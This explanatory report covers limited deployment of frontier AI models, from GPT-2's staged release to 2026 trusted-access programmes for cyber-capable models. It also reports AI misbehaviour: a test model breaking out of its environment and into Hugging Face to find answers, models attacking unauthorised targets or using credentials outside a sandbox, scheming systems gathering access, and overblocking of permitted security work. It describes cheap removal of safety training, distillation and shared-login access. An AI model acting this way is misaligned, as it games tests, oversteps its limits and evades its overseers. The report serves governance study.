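# Limited deployment of the most advanced AI systems: what mechanisms exist and what governance could do

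## What does it mean to limit the deployment of an AI system?

Limited deployment means putting an AI model into use with limits on who may use it, which functions are available, how many people it serves, or how long it is available. These limits matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because the skill that lets them repair software can also let them break into it. The developer of such a model can keep it in-house, offer it to chosen customers, open it to everyone through a website, or publish the model itself so that anyone can run a copy. By 2026 some developers had taken a middle course. Anthropic gave its model Mythos to dozens of organisations that maintain software infrastructure, according to *After Mythos*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. OpenAI set up an identity-checked programme for security work,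 which *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) places between closed and public release.

### From training to release

A model goes through several stages before outsiders can use it. In training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjusts its parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an answer. The first and largest part of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. A second round of training adapts the model to particular uses. The developer then combines it with other components, such as a chat window, web search and filters, to form a system. Deployment follows, and it can be internal, meaning the system is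 used inside the company that built it, or external, meaning private customers or the public can use it.

The order matters because developers use their strongest models internally first. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect a growing number of advanced systems to stay inside the company, possibly for as long as they are in use. An internal system can also differ a good deal from the product sold later. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to comply with any request, and internal systems that can read private code, write new code and launch training runs, which is more access than an outside customer's chatbot has.

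Where no law applies, the developer makes every decision, including whether to start or stop a training run. Many developers have written policies for this. These policies usually include the conditions under which the company would halt deployment or even development, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. The company writes those conditions and judges whether they have been met. Internal deployment needs only a decision by management, and it produces none of the user reports, press coverage or independent research that follow a public launch. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before and during testing.

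When a developer releases a model externally, it hands some of the decisions to other people. A business that builds a product on a hosted model chooses its own customers, within the developer's terms. Someone who downloads the weights can, in practice, decide everything about that copy, regardless of the developer's terms.

### Six things a developer can restrict

There are six kinds of restrictions. Each works quite differently on a hosted model, which stays on the developer's servers, than on a downloaded one.

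| Restriction | Example | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Approval of each customer, or tiers for different groups | Developer can suspend a customer | Recipients can pass copies on |
| Functions | Face recognition that works only on a set of celebrities | Developer can switch a function off | Users can retrain the model to restore it |
| Permissions | Whether the system may run code or alter files | Developer can revoke the tools it supplies | Whoever runs the copy sets them |
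| Volume | A cap on requests per user | Developer can lower the cap | Only the owner's hardware sets a limit |
| Place | The model runs only in the developer's data centres | Developer can shut the service down | The copy runs on any suitable machine |
| Time | A trial period, or larger groups at later dates | Developer can end access or postpone a stage | The copy has no expiry date |

Even the deployment of a hosted model is reversible only in a narrow sense. Withdrawing access prevents further use, but it does not retrieve the answers users already have or repair damage already done with them.

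### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

Staged release means widening access to a model, or releasing successively stronger versions of it, in steps, with a decision before each one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) calls the staged release of GPT-2 the canonical example of time as a policy instrument. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs, and published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters. OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), explains that the company feared the larger versions would help people write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abusive posts. OpenAI published the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

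OpenAI used the nine months to gather evidence. It signed agreements with four research institutions, including Cornell University, which studied how readily people fall for machine-written disinformation, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, which studied what extremists could do with the model. Staff also watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people discussing misuse, though less often by mid-May, and a handful of explicit plans for it. They found no large-scale misuse and no clear cases of people sharing malicious code.

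This was weak evidence of safety, as Solaiman and colleagues partly conceded. Monitoring forums picks up amateurs but misses state-backed groups, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Withholding the model was also becoming less effective. Students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University independently replicated it; the Munich student decided against publishing, while the Brown group released a similar model, partly to show that it could. By November OpenAI judged that secrecy no longer worked, because motivated people could reproduce the model anyway. OpenAI also could not undo a release. If serious misuse had appeared in June, it could have withheld the two larger versions, but other people already had the 355-million-parameter one on their computers.

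### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed a different arrangement, in which users work with the model but never receive it. Shevlane argues that a model, like other software, is both information, in the form of a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool. Publishing the file gives users both. If the file stays on the developer's servers and users send requests through an interface, they get only the tool.

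Shevlane did not count the release of GPT-2 as structured access. Model size was too blunt a control, since the smaller versions were worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones, and users could modify whatever they downloaded. He called the release selective disclosure, and doubted that this approach can ever separate good uses from bad. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its makers worried about offensive answers. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of it.

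Structured access needs two layers of control. The first governs how people use the model, through software measures such as training it to refuse some requests, and through procedures such as vetting customers, monitoring requests and removing users who break the rules. With GPT-3, OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), banned others (spam) and judged a third group, including social media posts, case by case. The second layer protects the first by preventing users from altering the model or building their own version of it. Without it, a user could retrain the model until it stopped refusing.

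One objection to limiting deployment in this way is that it gives the developer a great deal of power. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. He also argued that giving everyone a copy lets each person use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it, and that people who are already powerful may gain the most. For example, an employee cannot turn a workplace surveillance system on the boss. The second argument is a good reason not to equate open with democratic. The first depends on an outside body taking up the job, and until one does, the developer both writes and enforces the rules.

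### One model at four points on the gradient

AI release ranges from closed to open. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a simple interface, access through an API (which lets other software send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open, where the training data and code are also public. More open releases allow outsiders to study and audit more of the system but leave the developer with less control.

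The scale describes only what a developer offers. According to *Beyond Release* (2025), access also depends on resources, usability and whether the system is useful for the task. Most people can't in practice use released weights that are too large for an ordinary computer. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, add that choosing a release method does not settle who should have a given capability, a question they would leave to public bodies.

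Suppose someone uses a model that is good at finding software flaws to prepare an attack on a hospital's network.

If a company keeps a model to itself, anyone who misuses it is an employee. The developer can log every request, cut that person off, and change the model or shut it down the same day. It is less certain to notice the misuse, since internal systems often run with fewer safeguards and some staff can rewrite a system's standing instructions, and nobody outside the company would see any of this.

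The company can instead host the model for vetted organisations. It can then see which customer sent each request and suspend one customer without affecting the others. It is less able to tell who is using the model, because people share passwords and screens, as Solaiman points out. The restriction can also fail completely if the weights leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

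With a public API, the developer still sees the requests, but they now come from many people it doesn't know. It can ban an account, slow down all users' requests, tighten a filter for everyone or withdraw the model. It cannot recall an attack plan that someone has already saved, or a rival model that a customer has trained on the original model's answers, a technique called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who used distillation to produce highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples.

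Once a model's weights can be downloaded, the developer may know little beyond the fact that someone downloaded them. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, stress that there is no "undo". The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and an attacker has good reason not to. Removing safeguards is also cheap. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. A safety test of the published model is therefore weak evidence about the versions people are running.

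Seger and colleagues argue that openness has brought substantial net benefits to date, through outside scrutiny, faster progress and wider control over the technology. For some future models, however, they think the extreme risks may outweigh these benefits, and that staged release and structured access for researchers could provide some of the same benefits at less risk. The balance depends largely on whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. In ordinary software it tends to help defenders, who find and fix the flaws. Seger and colleagues argue that flaws in AI models are harder to fix and that the fixes are harder to spread.

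Commey objects that withholding a model delays only people who have no other route to the same ability. A state agency may steal the weights or use a foreign equivalent, while a small hospital's security team goes without. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lends this objection some support, as it estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months. But Commey does not conclude that release is better, because an open release gives nearly the whole ability to casual attackers, who have no substitute.

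### Misuse and misbehaviour

The hospital attack is a case of misuse, where a person wants to do harm and the model helps. A restriction may also aim to prevent misbehaviour, where the model causes harm that its user did not ask for. Misbehaviour ranges from simple errors to what researchers call loss of control, where a system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Stix and colleagues are most concerned with "scheming" systems, which covertly pursue goals that their makers did not intend.

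Vetting users helps mainly against misuse, by establishing that customers are who they claim to be and have a legitimate purpose. It does not restrain a misbehaving model, since an honest engineer at a bank can still give that model access to the bank's code. Limiting access to a small group of expert users helps somewhat, because there are fewer places for things to go wrong and experts are more likely to notice when they do. Limiting the system's permissions helps more, as does monitoring its actions, combined with the means to shut it down.

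An AI system can also misbehave before it is released. In one of the central scenarios described by Stix and colleagues, a company unknowingly uses a scheming system to automate its AI research, and the system gathers access and resources while doing that work. Banning public release would not reduce this danger. Monitoring also has a weakness here. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and their staff may struggle to verify the overseeing system.

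### Three tests for a mechanism

A sceptic could still object that there is no concrete mechanism for limiting deployment, only company decisions that can be reversed. Stix and colleagues wrote in 2025 that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". A year later, Americans for Responsible Innovation still described the oversight of frontier models as "voluntary" and "developer-controlled". Three tests help assess this objection, and the case of GPT-2 illustrates them.

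For a mechanism to stop a release, someone must be able to refuse, or at least postpone, a launch that would otherwise go ahead. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model for nine months, but no one outside the company had a say in the decision.

A decision about limiting deployment should depend on evidence that could have supported the opposite decision. OpenAI collected some evidence between release stages and wrote that signs of real misuse would affect the timing of later stages, but it had little ability to detect the most capable attackers.

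For a restriction to be enforceable, someone other than the developer must be able to hold the developer to it and stop others from getting around it. OpenAI's restriction on GPT-2 did not meet this standard. OpenAI was bound only by its own announcement, and it had no way to stop the group at Brown from publishing a similar model.

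## How have developers restricted their strongest models?

Developers host the strongest models of 2026 themselves and can control each customer's access, whereas OpenAI could restrict GPT-2 only by withholding its files. Most of the developers' restrictions concern computer security. Anthropic began in April by giving access to organisations it had chosen, and by December any security professional with a paid account could apply to its programme. OpenAI started with an identity check that individuals could complete online, and reserved its most permissive security models for smaller groups.

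### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's comparison with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Both models tried to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, which are working code that uses a flaw to break into a system or crash it. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits.

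Anthropic gave priority to organisations whose software many other people depend on. Its announcement named twelve, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 more organisations, which build or maintain critical software infrastructure, received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. It expected partners to search their own code for flaws and to run penetration tests, which simulate attacks on a system.

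Only accounts on an allow-list could use Claude Mythos Preview. Some partners reached the model through Amazon's cloud, and AWS told customers in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) that Amazon's staff would contact the organisations on the list directly. Maintainers of open-source software could apply for access through a separate Anthropic programme.

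On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new group included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The company estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also joined. Anthropic consulted its partners, software maintainers and the US government before the expansion.

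### Fable and Mythos: one model with two sets of safeguards

In the June announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need safeguards that it had not yet built and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had built either. One week later, it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class.

The likely explanation is that Anthropic accepted less precise safeguards. It had wanted safeguards that would stop attackers without blocking defenders, but for Fable 5 it tuned them conservatively and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that most questions about cybersecurity, chemistry and biology would go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected this in fewer than 5% of sessions.

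On the same day, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifted some safeguards for Mythos users. Verdict's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 with new safeguards and API access* also lists biology researchers among the recipients and describes the initial release as a partnership with the US government.

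A request to Fable 5 passes through classifiers, which are separate models that check for dangerous content. They flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, and distillation. Depending on its setup, Fable 5 then either refuses a flagged request or passes it to Opus 4.8. If it passes the request on, the user sees a message that a less powerful model is answering, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

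Claude Opus 5 has a similar safeguard. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, describes its two stages. First, a small detector called a probe reads the numbers inside the model as it processes each request. If the probe flags something, a second model judges both the request and the answer. These checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its stored memory, so a harmless question about a file can trigger the safeguard if the file contains attack code.

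Anthropic has since narrowed what it blocks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes the two models Anthropic released in November. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked security requests, and the stronger Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests. Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are as robust as before.

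That figure does not show whether the safeguards became more accurate. If a filter blocks 45 requests where it used to block 100, the other 55 may all have been harmless, or some may have come from attackers. To tell which, one would need to know how many dangerous requests got through. Anthropic also monitors usage across requests, which matters because an attacker can split a job into parts that look innocent separately.

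The two versions perform almost identically on work that the safeguards do not affect. On a benchmark of scientific tasks in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards intervened. During training, Anthropic also limited the model's gains in some research skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. This limit applies even to approved Mythos users because both versions went through the same training.

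### Applying for access to Mythos

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to include Mythos models, so users could apply for access instead of being hand-picked. This is a trusted-access programme, which gives vetted people capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers for security work, all of which include Mythos 5.2 but with different safeguards. A separate scheme covers the life sciences.

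| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

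Applicants first verify their identity. An individual shows a physical government-issued document, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and one of its administrators applies for everyone in it.

Applicants then describe their work, and those who want Red Team Access must also prove their experience. A penetration-testing firm can show a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent redacted report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

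Applicants also attest that they have certain security controls. For Red Team Access, these include background checks, company-controlled devices and logins that resist phishing (tricking someone into handing over a password). Attestation is a weaker check than inspection because it relies on the applicant's word.

Some applicants fail for reasons other than competence. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* said the company considers whether an applicant's legal environment could let someone compel access to the model. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation for Specialized Access. Members of Project Glasswing move into this tier without new approval for current models.

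Once a large organisation is approved, only the teams an administrator selects get access to the model. If a team with Red Team or Specialized Access exceeds its seat limit on Anthropic's developer platform, the whole organisation loses access until it removes the extra people. Approved users may work on their own organisation's code and systems. They may also look for flaws elsewhere on their own behalf, for example through bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. A firm that wants to use Mythos for clients needs further approval for each service, and its clients receive only finished work that its staff have reviewed. Anthropic bans some uses in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

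Logging lets Anthropic look for misuse after it has approved someone. By default, it keeps Mythos users' requests and answers for 30 days, but some customers have an exemption called zero data retention that lets them use the programme without this record. Anthropic is testing a replacement for them: automated monitoring of data stored in the customer's own systems.

Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

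By the end of 2026, Anthropic had opened Mythos to far more users than the roughly 200 organisations it had chosen by June. An independent bug hunter can apply to Defense Access with a passport and a paid account, though the programme does not cover writing exploits. Companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.2 outside the programme through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they get fixed. It limits what customers can do with the model, so Anthropic has less need to vet each of them.

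### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI based its restrictions on identity checks from the beginning. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which let individuals verify themselves automatically and face fewer obstacles in security work. Willison (2026) explains that users photographed a government identity document, which a company called Persona processed. OpenAI said a limited set of organisations could get more permissive models.

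OpenAI added more tiers to its cyber defence program on 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Users in the highest tier could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained further for security work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, the model refused fewer legitimate requests and could help users analyse a program without its source code.

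Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's release with Anthropic's narrower one, and OpenAI's was indeed broader at the lower tiers. But Willison noticed that people who wanted OpenAI's best security tools still had to fill in a separate application. Botcrawl reports that OpenAI also warned that customers whose use it could not see, including those with zero data retention, might face limits.

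OpenAI at first limited later versions to small groups. In June it offered an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber to only about 30 partners in its Daybreak programme, according to CyberMaterial. On 10 August OpenAI introduced two Daybreak tiers. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders and describes Daybreak Red as the tier for advanced work such as developing exploits.

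These tiers remove different layers of protection. OpenAI screens security requests to its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with filters outside the model. Approved Blue users skip those filters, but the model can still refuse because OpenAI trained it to. Red users get a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less.

OpenAI measured the effect with a set of advanced requests, including some for ways to bypass a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests because the model itself refused. OpenAI chose requests that ordinary defenders seldom need, so the result is weak evidence of how useful Blue is for everyday work such as reviewing code.

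To join either tier, users must verify their identity, agree to monitoring, commit to approved uses only, and sign legal attestations. Since 1 September, individual accounts have also required a hardware security key, a physical device that confirms a login.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra under its own risk policy, the Preparedness Framework. Its earlier models had reached only the level below, "High". A model at the Critical level can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, as The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* explains.

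In September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and released it anyway, with some functions restricted. The broadly released version can do defensive tasks, but OpenAI did not make all of the model's security capabilities equally accessible, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November, also with a Critical rating. OpenAI offered it first to selected Daybreak Red customers, and The Insider, citing The Verge, reported that all Red customers would get access in the following weeks. Mozilla and Cisco were among the companies already using it. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in a test of remote attacks, while Astra refused all of them, even under Daybreak Blue.

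OpenAI also added identity and account-security requirements for GPT-6 Cyber, and the model checks in with OpenAI more often on requests involving high-risk behaviour. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's statement that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak as a whole.

### Google's early access

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* offers advanced models to high-priority defenders before other customers, so that they can strengthen their systems before new threats arrive. These defenders include governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the members as a trusted group of the company's cloud customers, government agencies and security partners.

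Google also restricted initial access to its frontier model Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September, according to *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (Business Today, 2026). Early access restricts a model only for a time, so it helps defenders only if they can find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers get a model of similar strength.

### The main cases compared

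| Model and date in 2026 | What was withheld | From whom | Stated ground | Who chose the users | What ended or loosened the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The whole model | Everyone outside about 50, later 200, organisations | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Anthropic | Release of Fable 5 in June; applications for newer Mythos models from October |
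| Claude Mythos 5 and its successors, from June | High-risk security help and most biology research | Users of the public version, Fable | Possible use in cyberattacks or dangerous weapons | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | In force in December, but open to applicants |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, April | A version that refuses less | Users below the highest tiers | Attackers could use the same skills | OpenAI | Newer cyber models followed |
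| GPT-5.6-Cyber, August | A version that refuses less | Users outside Daybreak Red | Misuse, and misbehaviour by the model | OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber followed in November |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Some advanced security functions | The general public | Critical cyber capability | OpenAI | Refusals continued in November, even for Daybreak Blue users |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November | The whole model | Everyone except selected Daybreak Red customers | Critical cyber capability | OpenAI | Planned opening to all Red customers |

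Developers rarely gave everyone access to the withheld functions. Anthropic released a version of its model with those functions blocked, then let more people apply to use them. OpenAI moved its approved users to newer models.

The companies also chose nearly all the users. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that this makes them a new centre of power in the security industry, because a defender's competitive position now depends partly on access to models. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might be ideal for running such large security projects. Eight months later, Anthropic was still deciding who got access, with the US government involved in the top tier. The government could also override Anthropic's choices, as it did in 2026 when an export-control order made the company suspend Mythos 5 for every customer.

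### Where the restrictions failed

The most serious failure happened inside OpenAI, while the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model with reduced refusals on security tasks. Shivam reports in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* that the models found flaws in their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's identity checks were irrelevant because its own staff, rather than customers, were running the models.

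Approved customers have also received models that sometimes attack unauthorised targets. GPT-5.6-Cyber stayed within the authorised targets 94.49% of the time when OpenAI tested it without the standing instructions it adds in deployment. OpenAI had offered that model to Daybreak Red customers for three months before GPT-6 Cyber raised the figure to 99.93%.

Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Most scenarios could be solved only by escaping, so these rates show how readily the models broke out under pressure and can't be read as rates for ordinary use.

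Outsiders can also get around restrictions. Press reports have described unauthorised access to Mythos. Allow-lists are vulnerable to this because they admit whole organisations, whose employees and contractors may share a login. Anthropic's later seat limits and phishing-resistant logins make such access harder. Outsiders can also use distillation, which means training another model on the restricted model's outputs. Anthropic says this happens on an industrial scale and can reproduce Claude's abilities without the safeguards. The company reports that techniques it now uses in Fable 5.2 cut the amount of data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. This slows copying but may not prevent it, because even 1% of the data from an industrial-scale operation may be useful to a rival.

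Restrictions also fail when they block the people they are meant to help. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI built for vetted specialists, completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in the August test, and researchers had complained of persistent refusals. Anthropic warns approved users that its classifiers may still block permitted work. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some researchers feel Daybreak Blue leaves them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can run open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

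### What outsiders can check

It is easiest to check whether a restriction exists. Fable users see a message when their request goes to a weaker model. Researchers can also measure overblocking fairly well by sending the same harmless security questions to each new version and counting the refusals. They can't measure how many real attacks get through, because only the developer sees the attackers' requests.

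Anthropic's admission rules are public too, so outsiders can compare successive versions to follow how the company widens access, though they do not see the evidence behind each change. In October, Anthropic aimed to answer applicants within seven business days and had not opened applications for products built on the restricted models. By December, it aimed to answer Defense Access applicants within two days and was accepting some of those products.

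Outsiders can also check some of the reasons for a restriction. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, another DeepLearning.AI article, compared Anthropic's announcement to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and described the announcement as having elements of a publicity stunt. It noted that 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and that Anthropic had not said how many it had validated. Willison also thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was good publicity, but he checked Anthropic's report of a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. He found the published repair and traced the surrounding code back 27 years.

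For many of the flaws still awaiting repair, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a flaw's details that does not reveal them. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had written them down in April. A matching hash does not prove that the flaw is serious or that Mythos found it without help.

Outside specialists see more than the public does. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and a group called Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. They tested only the model, so their results cannot show whether Anthropic vets its customers properly.

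Vetting is the hardest part to verify. Anthropic named its launch partners but gave only a number for the other organisations in Project Glasswing. Outsiders cannot confirm that an approved firm does the background checks it attested to, or that Anthropic reviews its logs and removes people who break the rules. The US government at least sees the applications for Specialized Access, but in the lower tiers, which will admit most users, Anthropic makes vetting decisions without an outside reviewer.

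## What does a restricted release gain, what does it cost, and how long does it last?

A developer can withhold a model from the public, but it cannot stop other developers from building a similar one. The main argument for restricting a release is therefore that early access gives defenders time to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers have a tool that finds the same flaws. The benefit depends on how much they repair before then.

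### The head-start argument

Anthropic made this argument when it announced Project Glasswing in April 2026. It wrote that abilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely. In its May progress report, Anthropic added that if another company released a similar model without safeguards, almost anyone could exploit flawed software cheaply.

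The argument relies on an asymmetry between repair and attack. Once a defender has repaired a flaw and users have installed the repair, no later attacker can use it, however good their model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is especially hopeful about this. Software makers had long accepted that they could not remove every exploitable flaw, so they tried to make attacks too expensive for all but the richest attackers. After using Mythos Preview, the company wrote in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has repaired it.)

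This reasoning applies better to computer security than to biology. A software company can fix a flaw in days or weeks, but a new vaccine takes far longer, so a few months' head start on a biological danger gives less protection.

### How long the window lasts

The head start ends when people can get a model of similar ability without its developer's safeguards. This is usually an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Researchers estimate the length of the head start from the age of the closed models that the best open-weight model can match.

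| Measured by | Ability | Period | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. The four-month lag in 2026 corresponds to 8 points on that index, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October figure, listed in *Open-weight models*, comes from a separate cyber index. The best open-weight model on that index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

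*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compares Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 with closed models on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or analysing a program, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind.

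Both estimates could be too high or too low. AISI did not try hard to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap in general ability by almost a factor of two, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models.

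A lag of 4 to 7 months from 7 April would have put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. That may be too early, because AISI saw some of its largest ever jumps in cyber ability in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its estimate could not predict how soon open-weight models would repeat them. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and on Epoch's index it matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before the announcement was January or February, before Mythos Preview.

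The window is also shorter for defenders who get access later. On the same estimate, Anthropic's first partners had four to seven months, and the organisations that joined on 2 June had two to five months. A firm that applied when Anthropic opened the programme on 6 October had a month at most.

### A worked example

After someone finds a flaw, several people have to do more work before anyone is protected. For open-source software, Anthropic or an outside security firm first reproduces the flaw and checks how serious it is. They then report it to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers write a patch (a repair to the code), and users have to install it.

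By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws. The model rated 6,202 as high or critical severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

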